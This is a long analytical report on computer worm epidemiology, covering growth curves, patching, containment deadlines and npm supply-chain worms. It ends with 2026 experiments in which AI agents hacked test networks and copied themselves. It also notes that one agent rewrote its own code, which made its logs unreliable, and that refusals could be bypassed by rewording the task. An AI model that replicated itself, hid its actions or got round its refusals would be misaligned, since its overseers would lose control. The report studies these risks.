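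F-Secure had proposed a different method, which used the tally that each infected computer kept of the machines it had infected and sent when it asked for instructions. These tallies were unreliable. Those in SRI's records add up to 539 million infections, including 90 million reported by version A hosts at just 208,514 addresses in Chile. Conficker closed the Windows flaw on its hosts but left an opening for other copies of itself, so a computer could infect the same neighbour repeatedly and count it each time. F-Secure's method used only the highest tally from each address, but repeat infections inflated that too. The estimate of 15 million probably rests at least partly on this method.

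The last two rows show how much the estimates depend on how addresses are converted to computers. SecurityWeek took four million daily addresses to mean about two million computers, which allows for changing addresses. The upper end of the Working Group's range assumes about two computers per address, presumably to allow for machines that share one. Both adjustments are plausible, and the address counts alone are not enough to tell whether changing or shared addresses caused the larger error. The dates of the estimates also matter, because Conficker kept growing after SRI's census. It probably had several million hosts at its peak, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

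### A half-life of 77 weeks

For each of 62 countries, Asghari and colleagues divided the average number of infected addresses per hour by the number of broadband subscribers, and fitted their two-part curve to the result. Up to the peak at time t_P, the number of hosts follows

bots(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where r is the growth rate, M the ceiling and t₀ the time at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. After the peak it follows

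bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where H is the height of the peak and γ the decay rate. The curves fitted well, explaining at least 95 per cent of the variation in every country. The data began only in February 2009, after much of the early growth, so the decay rates are more reliable than the growth rates.

Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the worm appeared and long after the last relevant patch. The peak did not coincide with any arrest or new tool. Infections generally peaked earlier in countries where Conficker had grown faster, so the researchers concluded that the worm had run out of vulnerable machines.

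The median decay rate was 0.009. The paper's own conversion to a yearly decline multiplies this by 52, so the unit is one week. The half-life, the time in which the infected population halves, is therefore

ln 2 / γ = 0.693 / 0.009 = 77 weeks

or about a year and a half. That is a decline of 37 per cent a year. In countries with the slowest decline, where γ was about 0.005, the half-life was 139 weeks. The fastest countries lost more than half of their infected hosts each year. At the median rate, a population needs almost ten years to fall to 1 per cent of its peak. By comparison, the share of Code Red's victims without a patch roughly halved during August 2001 alone.

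### Why some countries had more infections

At the peak, the hourly number of infected addresses ranged from 0.01 per cent of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1 per cent in others. Countries where Windows XP and Vista had a larger market share had more infections (a correlation of 0.55), which explains part of the difference. Faster broadband did not speed up the worm's growth; the correlation was slightly negative, probably because countries with fast connections were also richer.

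After adjusting for the share of XP and Vista, Asghari and colleagues tested two further factors: an index of each country's information technology development and the estimated share of its software that was unlicensed. Together these explained 78 per cent of the remaining variation in peak infections. With development held constant, countries one standard deviation above the mean for unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections as countries one standard deviation below it. The same comparison for low and high development gave a factor of 2.2.

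A plausible explanation is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the copy. Microsoft did offer security patches for unlicensed copies, although some patches required an earlier update. The regression cannot establish that this is the cause, because unlicensed software is also more common in poorer countries, which differ in many other ways.

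These factors explain how many computers were infected much better than how long the infections lasted. Countries with high infection peaks did not generally clean up slowly. Belarus, for example, had a peak well above the median and the fastest decline of any country.

### No visible effect from national anti-botnet centres

Several governments and internet industries had set up centres to help people remove malware. Germany's, which opened in 2010, identified infected customers, had their internet providers notify them, and offered removal tools and a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues compared seven countries with such centres (Australia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) with the rest. The decay rates of the two groups did not differ clearly (p = 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time).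 Some of the seven had low peaks, but so did similar countries without a centre.

The centres worked mainly through internet providers, and consumer providers accounted for between 64 and 89 per cent of the infected addresses in these countries in 2010. Most infected computers were therefore not in company or university networks, where the centres could have missed them. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes also said they had passed Conficker data on to the providers.

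The providers may have done little with the data. Contacting customers costs money, and Conficker no longer seemed dangerous once the Working Group controlled its domain names. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of the Dutch centre, also suggests that providers had less reason to act on Conficker than on machines sending spam. Asghari and colleagues thought ignoring these computers was a mistake. About 15 per cent of the addresses of computers infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent and serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker logs over the same six weeks. Changing and shared addresses may have inflated the overlap, but it was still 6 per cent when the researchers compared the logs day by day.

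A comparison with only seven countries on one side could easily miss a moderate effect. The German centre also opened after much of the country's response to Conficker had taken place. Individual providers may have achieved more. In the Netherlands, where the two largest providers ran their own programmes, consumer networks' share of the country's infected addresses fell from 72 per cent in 2010 to 37 per cent in 2013. Two North American providers that notified customers themselves also ranked well on peak infections, although they told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again.

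### Old machines or new infections

Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's decline with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista, because if people rarely clean their computers, an infection might end only when they buy a new one. The two rates were weakly correlated, at 0.26, and in many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows. The researchers concluded that people with infected computers were less likely than average to replace them. They also suggested that some hosts might be forgotten devices that run Windows but that nobody uses as computers.

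A slow decline in the total can also hide a rapid turnover of infected computers. Suppose about four million computers carried Conficker in May 2009, the upper limit from SRI's figures earlier that year. Symantec's estimate of 50,000 new infections a day would then have added almost 9 per cent to that number every week. The total did not grow nearly that fast over the rest of the year, so computers must have been losing the worm almost as quickly as others caught it. At that rate, an infection would last about 11 weeks on average. The turnover would be negligible only if Symantec's estimate were far too high.

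The Rendon Group lists no method by which version C could attack new computers. Version C fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, a half-life of about five months. Versions A and B, which could infect new computers, stayed roughly level over the same period. This suggests that new infections did much to keep their numbers up, although version C's hosts may have differed in other ways, and the publicity before 1 April may have prompted more people to check their computers.

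Reinfection was common within organisations. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* reports that several cleaned their computers and found them infected again after a restart, so the researchers wrote a program to immunise computers against the worm. People also reinstalled the worm when they copied back files they had saved to a USB drive before cleaning a computer. In eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*, a former network administrator describes a law firm whose internet telephones had connection problems because infected Windows XP machines kept attacking other machines on the same network.

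Reinfection and old machines are compatible explanations. In the growth equation with disinfection, the number of infected hosts falls at a net rate of

γ = d − K(1 − a)

where d is the rate at which hosts lose the worm and K(1 − a) the rate at which each host infects new ones. If the two are almost equal, γ is small even when owners clean their machines quickly. The infected population then stays near its plateau and shrinks mainly because the plateau does, as people patch or replace vulnerable computers. In that case the 77 weeks would measure how fast vulnerable computers disappeared, rather than how long an average computer stayed infected. The sinkhole data cannot settle how far this was true, because they record addresses and do not follow individual machines.

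### Counts after 2014

Asghari and colleagues' data end in September 2014, when nearly a million computers still carried the worm. A year later, the Working Group's estimate was over 600,000 addresses, according to Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* gives over 700,000 for about the same time. If Cluley's figure is a daily count, like the four million of 2011, the number halved every 17 to 21 months from 2011 to 2015, depending on the month of the 2011 count. This agrees well with the fitted median of 77 weeks, or just under 18 months.

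At that half-life, 600,000 addresses in late 2015 would shrink to between 3,000 and 4,000 by the end of 2026. This estimate assumes that the decay rate stayed constant for another eleven years, but a more recent malware program, Crackonosh, gives some reason to doubt that. *Hunting in the Dark* (2025) reports that Crackonosh fell from about 90,000 addresses a day in October 2022 to 40,000 in January 2024 and 26,000 in February 2025. Its half-life lengthened from about 13 months over the first interval to 21 months over the second. If Conficker's decline slowed in the same way, considerably more than 4,000 addresses would remain.

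## What set the speed, the ceiling and the decline of these worms

Code Red, Slammer, Witty, Conficker and Mirai differed more than a thousandfold in speed and several hundredfold in size. In the table, "est." marks figures based on calculation or indirect evidence rather than a direct count.

| Worm | Year | Days from patch to outbreak | Early doubling time | Vulnerable population | Time to saturation | Main cause of decline |
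|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 2001 | 23 | 23–26 minutes | 400,000 (est.) | 14 hours (est.) | Programmed stop, then patching |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | About 180 | 6–8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Under 10 minutes (est.) | Filtering of its traffic, then repairs (est.) |
| Witty | 2004 | At least 1 | 4 minutes (est.) | 12,000 | 45 minutes | Damage to its hosts' disks |
| Conficker | 2008 | 28 | Under 3 hours (est.) | Several million (est.) | About 2 years (est.) | Patching and replacement of old computers (est.) |
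| Mirai | 2016 | No patch (factory-set passwords) | 76 minutes (doubtful) | Unknown; up to 600,000 infected | Levelled off below saturation | Restarts, then action by network operators (est.) |

A worm's contact rate mostly set its speed, and the number of hosts with the same flaw mostly set its ceiling. Patching came too late to change the first wave, but it shaped the decline. All three claims have exceptions, and the one about patching is weaker than it seems.

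### Speed and the contact rate

Of these five worms, Slammer and Witty had the fewest vulnerable hosts and grew fastest, while Conficker had the most and probably grew slowest. In the formula K = sN / 2^32, a random scanner's growth rate K rises with both its scan rate s and the number of vulnerable hosts N, but scan rates varied far more than populations did. They ranged from about 4,000 probes per second for Slammer to perhaps 0.4 for Conficker, a factor of ten thousand, whereas the largest population was only a few hundred times the smallest. Code Red's second outbreak shows the effect of population size when the scan rate stays the same. The same program had fewer unpatched machines to infect and grew less than half as fast as in the first outbreak.

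Mirai grew more slowly than its contact rate suggests. Most of its devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes per second, enough for about six small packets, which is close to Code Red's scan rate. At that rate, with 300,000 vulnerable devices, the formula gives a doubling time of just under half an hour, while the published figure is 76 minutes. The formula assumes that every contact with a vulnerable host leads to an infection, but most of Mirai's login attempts failed.

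The formula is even less useful for Nimda, a September 2001 worm that spread in at least five ways, including email and shared folders. Staniford and colleagues report that at one laboratory, connection attempts from Nimda hosts rose from almost nothing to nearly 100 per second within half an hour. Nobody could have predicted that increase from a scan rate, because many of the infections did not come from scanning.

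### The ceiling

Code Red, Slammer and Witty each exploited one flaw and infected most or nearly all of the reachable machines that had it. Each worm's ceiling was therefore more or less fixed before its release by how many people ran the affected product without the patch.

Conficker and Mirai had no such fixed limit, because people kept adding ways for them to spread. Conficker's second version could also guess passwords and spread on removable drives, and the number of devices infected with Mirai roughly doubled after a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. Restarting a device removed Mirai, which kept the number of infections below the ceiling at any given time.

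Some of the largest outbreaks needed no software flaw. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, lists the email worm ILOVEYOU of 2000 with about 50 million infected systems, over a hundred times as many as Code Red. ILOVEYOU spread when people opened an attachment, so the number of people who would open it limited its spread. It was a virus by the definition used for the five worms in the table, which spread without human action.

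### Patches that existed but were not installed

Every worm in the table that exploited a software flaw appeared after the vendor had released a fix. How long the fix had been available made little visible difference, and Slammer still spread six months after its fix came out.

Once an outbreak had begun, owners patched their machines far more slowly than the worm spread. In late July 2001 the number of patched machines among Code Red's victims was growing by 1.5 per cent a day. At that rate, it would have grown by about 0.4 per cent in the six hours Code Red took to infect half its hosts.

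However, this comparison leaves out machines that were patched before the outbreak, because they never appear in the records. Patching came too late only when it was done during the outbreak. The 75,000 hosts that Slammer infected were those left vulnerable after six months of patching, and nobody knows how many it would have infected if no one had patched.

The evidence that patching controlled the late decline comes mainly from Code Red. Witty's hosts disappeared because the worm ruined their disks. Restarts cleared Mirai from devices, which could then be infected again, and the patch for Conficker's original flaw did not block the other ways the later version spread. In each of these long declines, the worm ran short of machines it could infect again, whether their owners had patched, replaced or lost them.

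### How quickly a defence would have had to react

If owners cannot patch fast enough, the network might still be able to block the worm's traffic. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues calculated how fast and widespread such a defence would have to be. They noted that most Code Red hosts took sixteen days to remove the flaw, and that thousands still had it after six weeks.

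One study simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and ten probes per second, and counted a defence as completely effective if it kept infections to 1 per cent after 24 hours. Because chance strongly affects a worm's early spread, the study required this result in 95 per cent of the simulated outbreaks. Without a defence, the worm infected an average of 55 per cent of vulnerable hosts in four hours, but the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence was 80 per cent.

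One containment method was address blacklisting, in which every network discards traffic from addresses known to be infected. It worked if the system reacted within 20 minutes. The other was content filtering, in which every network discards packets containing a pattern of bytes that identifies the worm. It worked if the system reacted within two hours.

The growth equation explains both limits. If every network blocks a host at a time R after its infection, the host has infected about KR others by then. The epidemic dies out if KR is less than one, so the longest permissible reaction time is 1/K. For the simulated worm that is

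2^32 / (10 × 360,000) = 1,193 seconds

or almost exactly 20 minutes. A blacklist has to keep meeting this deadline for each newly infected host. A content filter stops all copies at once, so it only has to start working before the worm has spread far. It loses this advantage if the worm changes its code with every copy, because each copy then needs a filter of its own.

The same reasoning gives reaction times for three of the real worms, if every network takes part and the early luck is average:

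| Worm | Blacklisting must react within (1/K) | Filtering must start within (to stop at 10% infected) |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 33–38 minutes (est.) | 6 hours (est.) |
| Witty | 6 minutes (est.) | 13 minutes (est.) |
| SQL Slammer | 9–12 seconds (est.) | 77–111 seconds (est.) |

A well-organised group of people might have met the six-hour deadline for Code Red. For Slammer, the first public warning came more than an hour and a half after the worm had reached full strength. Moore and colleagues concluded that a useful defence would have to detect the worm and react automatically, within minutes. They also discussed a proposal to limit how fast any computer may contact new addresses. If every computer had this limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, but still exponentially.

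Containment depended on which networks took part as well as on reaction time. To test this, the researchers mapped Code Red's actual victims onto the 11,582 networks that made up the internet in July 2001, and simulated content filtering that began after two hours. Even when 75 per cent of customer networks had filters at their borders, the worm infected more than a quarter of the hosts within a day. Filters at the largest internet providers worked much better, because most traffic passes through those few companies. With the top 20 taking part, the worm infected a minority of hosts, and with the top 40, less than 5 per cent.

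Even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent against a worm sending 100 probes per second, however fast they reacted. Together they covered 98.9 per cent of the paths between vulnerable hosts. Infections would still double about every two hours on average through the remaining 1.1 per cent, and faster where the unprotected paths cluster.

### WannaCry: an outbreak cut short

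WannaCry encrypted the files on its hosts and demanded payment. It began to spread on 12 May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. Each copy looked up a domain name before doing anything else, and this check acted as a kill switch. About seven hours into the outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the name. New copies that could reach it then shut down without encrypting files, which greatly slowed the worm's spread.

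Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry infected about 230,000 systems. About 400 million had the flaw before the patch came out, so the worm infected less than 0.1 per cent of them. Many owners had patched by May, and firewalls shielded other machines, but the outbreak was also interrupted, so its size doesn't show how many systems the worm could have infected.

There is no doubling time to compare with those in the table either. Nguyen, Alain and Francois (2024), in *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?*, measured up to 16 infections in 100 seconds and found that nearly 20 per cent of infections took less than 50 seconds. These figures describe the fastest burst and the speed of individual infections, not the growth of the whole infected population.

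The kill switch did more to contain the worm in seven hours than the patch had done in two months, but it was available to defenders only by accident, because the worm's creators had left it in the code. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the attack caused about $1 billion in damage, and they think it could have caused around $100 billion without the kill switch and with other modest changes.

### Why fast worms became rarer

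Tom Johansmeyer's list of major outbreaks, the best that Halstead and Righetti could find, runs to 2023 and has 17 worms. Thirteen date from 1999 to 2004. The other four are Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

The decline is less steep for worms in the strict sense, because most of the early entries spread by email and needed someone to open an attachment. Seven of the 17 could spread without user action: four in the six years to 2004 (Code Red, Nimda, Slammer and Sasser) and three in the next nineteen (Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya). That still looks like a real decline, but the numbers are tiny. The list, which omits Witty and Mirai, includes only attacks for which some public source claimed more than $800 million in damage, and both Johansmeyer and the GovAI paper question those claims.

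Halstead and Righetti give better evidence for why worms declined. Microsoft introduced a regular patching schedule in 2003 in response to worms. In 2004 it made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, and the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5 to 90 per cent. For a flaw with an existing patch, that would cut the vulnerable population from 95 to 10 per cent of machines, reducing both the ceiling and the growth rate of a randomly scanning worm by a factor of 9.5. Meanwhile, filters removed most of the messages that email worms sent.

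Firewalls further reduced the number of reachable hosts. A Windows XP update in August 2004 turned on the built-in firewall by default, and home routers generally drop unsolicited incoming connections. Either can keep a scanning worm from reaching a vulnerable computer. Conficker still found millions of hosts in 2008 and 2009, partly because so many computers lacked the patch, and Mirai spread among cameras and routers that had neither automatic updates nor a firewall in front of them.

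IPv6 defeats random scanning, but it cannot explain a decline that began around 2005, when hardly anyone used it. Computers with an IPv6 address often also have an IPv4 address, so IPv6 fully protects only those that can't be reached over IPv4.

Attackers' motives changed too. Criminals who want money have reasons to avoid a worm that infects everyone, since it attracts the police and leaves them with thousands of small ransoms to negotiate. Conficker became "too hot to use" for the group behind it, according to the GovAI report. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000. North Korea, which apparently released the worm, later stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange in a targeted attack.

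### Are powerful exploits the bottleneck?

Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle today is a shortage of what they call elite exploits. These exploits work without any action by the victim, let the attacker run any code with an administrator's privileges or higher, and affect more than 10 million systems. Halstead and Righetti aim to estimate the damage if AI systems made such exploits easier to develop.

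Their main evidence is the leak that led to WannaCry. The US National Security Agency had developed an exploit called EternalBlue, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. WannaCry used it four weeks later, and Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine on 27 June. Work on both had begun before the leak. In February, researchers had found an early version of WannaCry that could not yet spread by itself, which fits the idea that its developers lacked only a suitable exploit.

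The time and money involved support the same conclusion. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing EternalBlue, while programs comparable to the ones that encrypted or wiped files in the two worms now sell for about $1,000. The paper has little information on how much skilled labour the rest of the work took.

Another possible explanation for the use of a leaked exploit is that Russia or North Korea already had exploits of this quality but preferred to save them for espionage, because using one in a worm reveals it to everybody. EternalBlue was already public and patched, so they lost nothing by using it. Halstead and Righetti cannot decide between the two explanations, but they point out that such exploits are scarce in either case, even for states.

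They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, who broadly agreed that developing the exploit is much harder than the other steps. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, because the survey had only about 20 respondents and all of them had first received a 16-page version of the report's argument. Views on motives differed widely. The report put the chance that at least one established criminal or terrorist group would release a destructive worm in a given year, if it could, at 4 per cent. The median expert said 60 per cent and the median forecaster 90.

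The worm record supports a narrower claim, that the scarcity of elite exploits matters most for attacks on ordinary, reasonably well-maintained computers. Halstead and Righetti classify neither Code Red nor Slammer as using an elite exploit, and Mirai began with only a list of factory-set passwords. A worm can evidently spread fast and far without an elite exploit if it finds a population of neglected machines. Even for attacks on well-maintained computers, Halstead and Righetti mention alternatives, such as combining several weaker exploits or relying on some user action.

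NotPetya first reached its victims through accounting software that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used. Besides exploits, it used passwords taken from the memory of other machines on the same network, which let it infect patched machines.

### Shai-Hulud: growth without scanning

Since 2025 a family of worms known as Shai-Hulud has spread almost entirely through trusted software and stolen credentials. Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are pieces of code that others have published for reuse. The main public registry for JavaScript packages is npm, where infected versions of several popular packages appeared on 15 September 2025. According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), the worm searched each machine that installed one of them for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it published infected versions of the packages the token gave access to.

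Wiz, a security company, counted more than 100 infected packages in this first wave, and Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) gives about 180. A second wave on 24 November was much larger. The worm posted the data it stole in new public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub, so its progress was easy to follow. Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025) reports about 1,000 new repositories every 30 minutes and at least 700 infected packages. Within a few hours there were more than 19,000 of these repositories.

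A rate of 1,000 per half hour is not a doubling time, and the outbreak may not have had a meaningful one. According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), two packages caused over 60 per cent of the infections, so the pace depended largely on how often people and automated systems installed those two, rather than on a long chain of hosts infecting hosts. The number of repositories, which eventually passed 30,000, overstates the number of infected machines. Wiz retrieved about 24,000 files describing the infected systems, and only about half were unique. Developers' machines accounted for 23 per cent of infections, and most of the rest were on systems that build and test software automatically.

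For a worm that spreads through packages, the equivalent of K is the product of three numbers: how many times per hour an infected package is installed, the share of installations that expose a usable publishing token, and the number of uninfected packages each token gives access to. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the address space, so IPv6 offers no protection. The worm also doesn't need a flaw in the host's software. It spreads only when a package is installed, but build systems install packages automatically all day.

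The second wave stayed active longer than earlier worms of this kind, but it slowed sharply on the first day because packages come from a central registry. By 11:46 UTC, about seven and a half hours after a researcher at the security company Aikido noticed the outbreak, the affected companies and npm had removed the main infected versions. New repositories fell to a few dozen a day within a week, although more than 200 appeared in just over 12 hours on 1 December. Around then, over 60 per cent of the npm tokens the worm had leaked were still valid. Cancelling stolen tokens limits this kind of worm as patching limits a scanning worm, and owners were slow to do both.

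The largest successor so far, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026, when attackers took over the account of a programmer who maintains keyv, a widely used package for storing data. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by the next day it had infected more than 430 packages with a combined two billion monthly installations. *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (Elastic Security Labs, 2026) describes how the worm automatically infected every other package that the maintainer was allowed to publish. One stolen credential can thus add a batch of packages at once, so the total rises in jumps, not by the steady doubling every 2.7 hours or so that exponential growth from one package to 430 in a day would imply.

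Counts of ChainDrop's size disagree as well. The security company StepSecurity found 444 packages with 2,212 infected versions, according to BTW Media. Aikido found at least 868 packages but only about 1,380 versions, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026). Timing alone cannot explain why Aikido counted more packages but fewer versions, so the companies must have applied different criteria or covered different parts of the outbreak.

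ChainDrop used automatic updating, one of the defences against scanning worms, to spread. The attackers published infected versions through the project's normal release process, so those versions carried valid proof of origin, and systems that fetch new versions automatically could install them like any other update. In *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026), the technology writer Rod Trent says such attacks went "from novel to ordinary" during 2026. Self-spreading software as a whole is not rare, although fast worms like Slammer still are.

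### The worms that nobody measured

The measured worms are a biased sample, because researchers could measure only those that spread widely and conspicuously. Network telescopes detect the most active scanners best. Conficker infected millions of hosts but scanned so quietly that its first days left little usable data. Shai-Hulud sent no random probes, and outsiders could count its victims only because it posted their data publicly under a recognisable name.

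In 2002 Staniford and colleagues described a "contagion" worm that would avoid detection by spreading more slowly than Code Red and hiding in the ordinary traffic between machines. They argued that it could reach 10 million hosts. No growth curve exists for such a worm, which may mean that nobody has released one or that one has spread undetected.

Records of worms that failed to spread are also scarce. The first version of Code Red is one of the few with a detailed record, and only because its fixed list of targets happened to include addresses that researchers were monitoring. Kephart and White likewise never came across most of the known DOS viruses in their survey of office PCs. Some outbreaks are now discovered while they are still small, but nobody collects these cases systematically. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September Aikido found a known Shai-Hulud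 program in four package releases, 111 days after its last appearance.

The doubling times in the table therefore show how fast a successful worm can spread, not how fast a typical one does. They also don't show how often a newly released worm succeeds. To estimate that, researchers would need records of the worms that infected a dozen machines and then died out.

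## AI agents that copied themselves across test networks

Nobody knows how many worms fail on the open internet, but researchers who release one on a closed test network know exactly how many hosts there are and can count every failure. In 2026, three groups ran such tests with AI agents. An agent is a program that lets a language model choose an action, carries it out on a computer and shows the model the result so that it can choose the next one.

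In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) let an agent spread through a network of 33 hosts for a week. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured how often various models could copy an AI model onto a vulnerable server, and then ran a chain of three copies. They did this work for Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe tests by the AI company Anthropic on cheap television boxes and emulated Android devices.

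Each copy of Slammer was the complete worm, but an AI agent has at least two parts, the model and the surrounding program (often called a harness) that gives the model its instructions and tools. These can run on different machines, so a new host may receive only the program, or a weaker model than the one that attacked it, and such a copy cannot keep spreading on its own.

| Experiment | Hosts to infect | Copies made | Model that directed the spread | What a new host received |
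|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | 33 | 20.4 on average, in 15 trials | An open-weight model on a shared pool of processors | The agent program |
| Air and colleagues (chain) | 3 | 3 | Qwen3.6-27B, on the most recently infected host | The same model and its program |
| Zhou and Freeman | 8 | All 8 in four of five trials | GLM-5.2 | The agent program and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B |

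### Twenty hosts in a week

Guan and colleagues built a virtual company network of servers, workstations and small connected devices, and planted at least one known type of weakness on each machine. In each trial, they started one agent on an attacking machine and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU).

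On average the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 of the 33 hosts, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy on 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. The paper's figure of 73.8 per cent for the share of the network taken over is 23.1 as a share of 31.3; as a share of all 33 hosts it is 70 per cent. The number of copies varied between trials, with a reported spread of 3.2 either way.

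These counts are better than any for the historical worms because the researchers could check the hosts directly for running copies, and didn't have to infer the population from stray probes or changing addresses. They checked the hosts as well as the agent's logs because the agent sometimes rewrote its own code, which made the logs unreliable.

Attempts to take control of a host succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and once an agent had control, it started a copy in 88 per cent of cases. Other copies later retried the hosts that had resisted. The vulnerable population is therefore harder to define than for a scanning worm such as Slammer, which could infect only machines with a particular flaw, so sending a second packet to the same machine made no difference. A host that withstands five attempts by an AI agent may be compromised on the sixth, so the number of hosts the worm can infect depends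 partly on how long it keeps trying.

The range of hosts an agent can take over can also grow after its model is released. Guan and colleagues added three hosts with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. When the agent could consult published information about those flaws, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

### Why the growth was not exponential

Averaged over the 15 trials, the number of copies rose linearly at first and then levelled off. Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the size of the network and the difficulty of compromising the remaining hosts, both of which would slow any worm. The initial linear growth is more surprising, because in exponential growth each new copy raises the rate at which further copies appear, but here the overall rate stayed about the same.

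Copies of the original agent went on to make copies of their own. The worm's family trees reached 5.1 generations on average, and seven in two of the trials, which could not have happened if the original agent had done all the copying.

The network was also small. When ten of 33 hosts are infected, growth per infected host in the logistic equation is down by 30 per cent, and a worm that starts from one host reaches ten after little more than three doublings. A worm also tends to infect the easy hosts first, so later copies face harder targets.

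Coordination between the agents would have flattened the curve further. Each agent reserved a host before attacking it, so no two agents worked on the same one. This saves effort, but it also limits the number of simultaneous attacks to the number of free hosts. With 20 copies running and 13 hosts left, at least seven copies have nothing to attack.

Then there are the processors. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several copies of the network at once, so a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for all the agents. Suppose that this capacity limits the worm, that G processors are available and that each supports c successful infections per hour. The number of infected hosts I then follows

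dI/dt = cG

which is a straight line if G is constant. Growth can be exponential only if G rises along with I. In these trials it could not, because capturing one of the five hosts designated as having a GPU let the worm launch extra agents but added nothing to the pool.

It is unclear whether the pool was ever busy enough to slow the agents. Guan and colleagues warn that it may have made the early spread too fast, since a worm with only one captured processor might have spread more slowly than theirs did. A fixed pool can have both effects, because it gives the first agents more capacity than they would have had on their own but does not grow as the agents multiply.

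In a separate test with real GPUs attached to the hosts, the worm installed a working copy of the model and launched an agent in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69 per cent, so it could have added computing capacity at least some of the time. The paper describes the worm as self-sustaining, which is a reasonable inference from this test and the main trials together. But the researchers supplied the computing power in the main trials, which produced the growth curve, so those trials did not measure how fast a population grows when it runs entirely on processors it has captured.

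Averaging the trials may have straightened the line a little more. If rapid growth began at different times in different trials, the average curve rises more gradually than the curve for any single trial.

### A doubling time of about 38 hours

The population grew from one agent to an average of 21.4, counting the original, in 168 hours. That is log₂(21.4), or 4.4 doublings, one every 38 hours on average. Slammer's published doubling time of 8.5 seconds is about 16,000 times shorter (23,000 times if Slammer doubled every six seconds).

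The 38-hour doubling time summarizes the week and is not a growth rate. The growth was not exponential, so the result depends on when the measurement ends. If the worm had made all its copies in the first three days, the calculation would still give 38 hours for the whole week, but 16 hours for those three days. A logistic curve with the same starting and final numbers has an initial doubling time of 29 hours. The average time between new copies, 8.2 hours, is probably more informative.

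Slammer spent nearly all its time searching for vulnerable machines, whereas the agent hardly had to search because every host on the network was vulnerable. The agent spent most of its eight hours per copy working out how to get into particular machines and set itself up there. On a network where most machines were not vulnerable, it would also need time to search for those that were.

Nothing removed the worm either, because the hosts had no antivirus software or active monitoring. The loss rate d in the growth equation was therefore zero. The researchers had also deliberately given the worm no means of hiding, which would matter on a monitored network.

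### From 6 to 81 per cent in nine months

Palisade's main tests involved one target at a time, so each run produced either one copy or none. The agent first had to break into the target, and a run counted as a success only if the newly installed model answered requests. In earlier work, agents had typically started with access to the target. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a model with such access copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts.

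Some models refused to take part in some runs, usually because they judged the access to be unauthorised. Air and colleagues leave those runs out of their success rates. The last column puts them back in:

| Model | Successes / runs without refusal | Success rate | Success rate including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
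| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models have private weights, while the Qwen models are open-weight. Refusals slow a population's growth, as failures do, but they are a weak limit because they depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task. Someone who wanted to spread an agent could choose the wording that worked best.

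Because 36 runs is a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 2 to 18 per cent for Opus 4 and 65 to 90 per cent for Opus 4.6. They are still far apart, and the improvement took only nine months.

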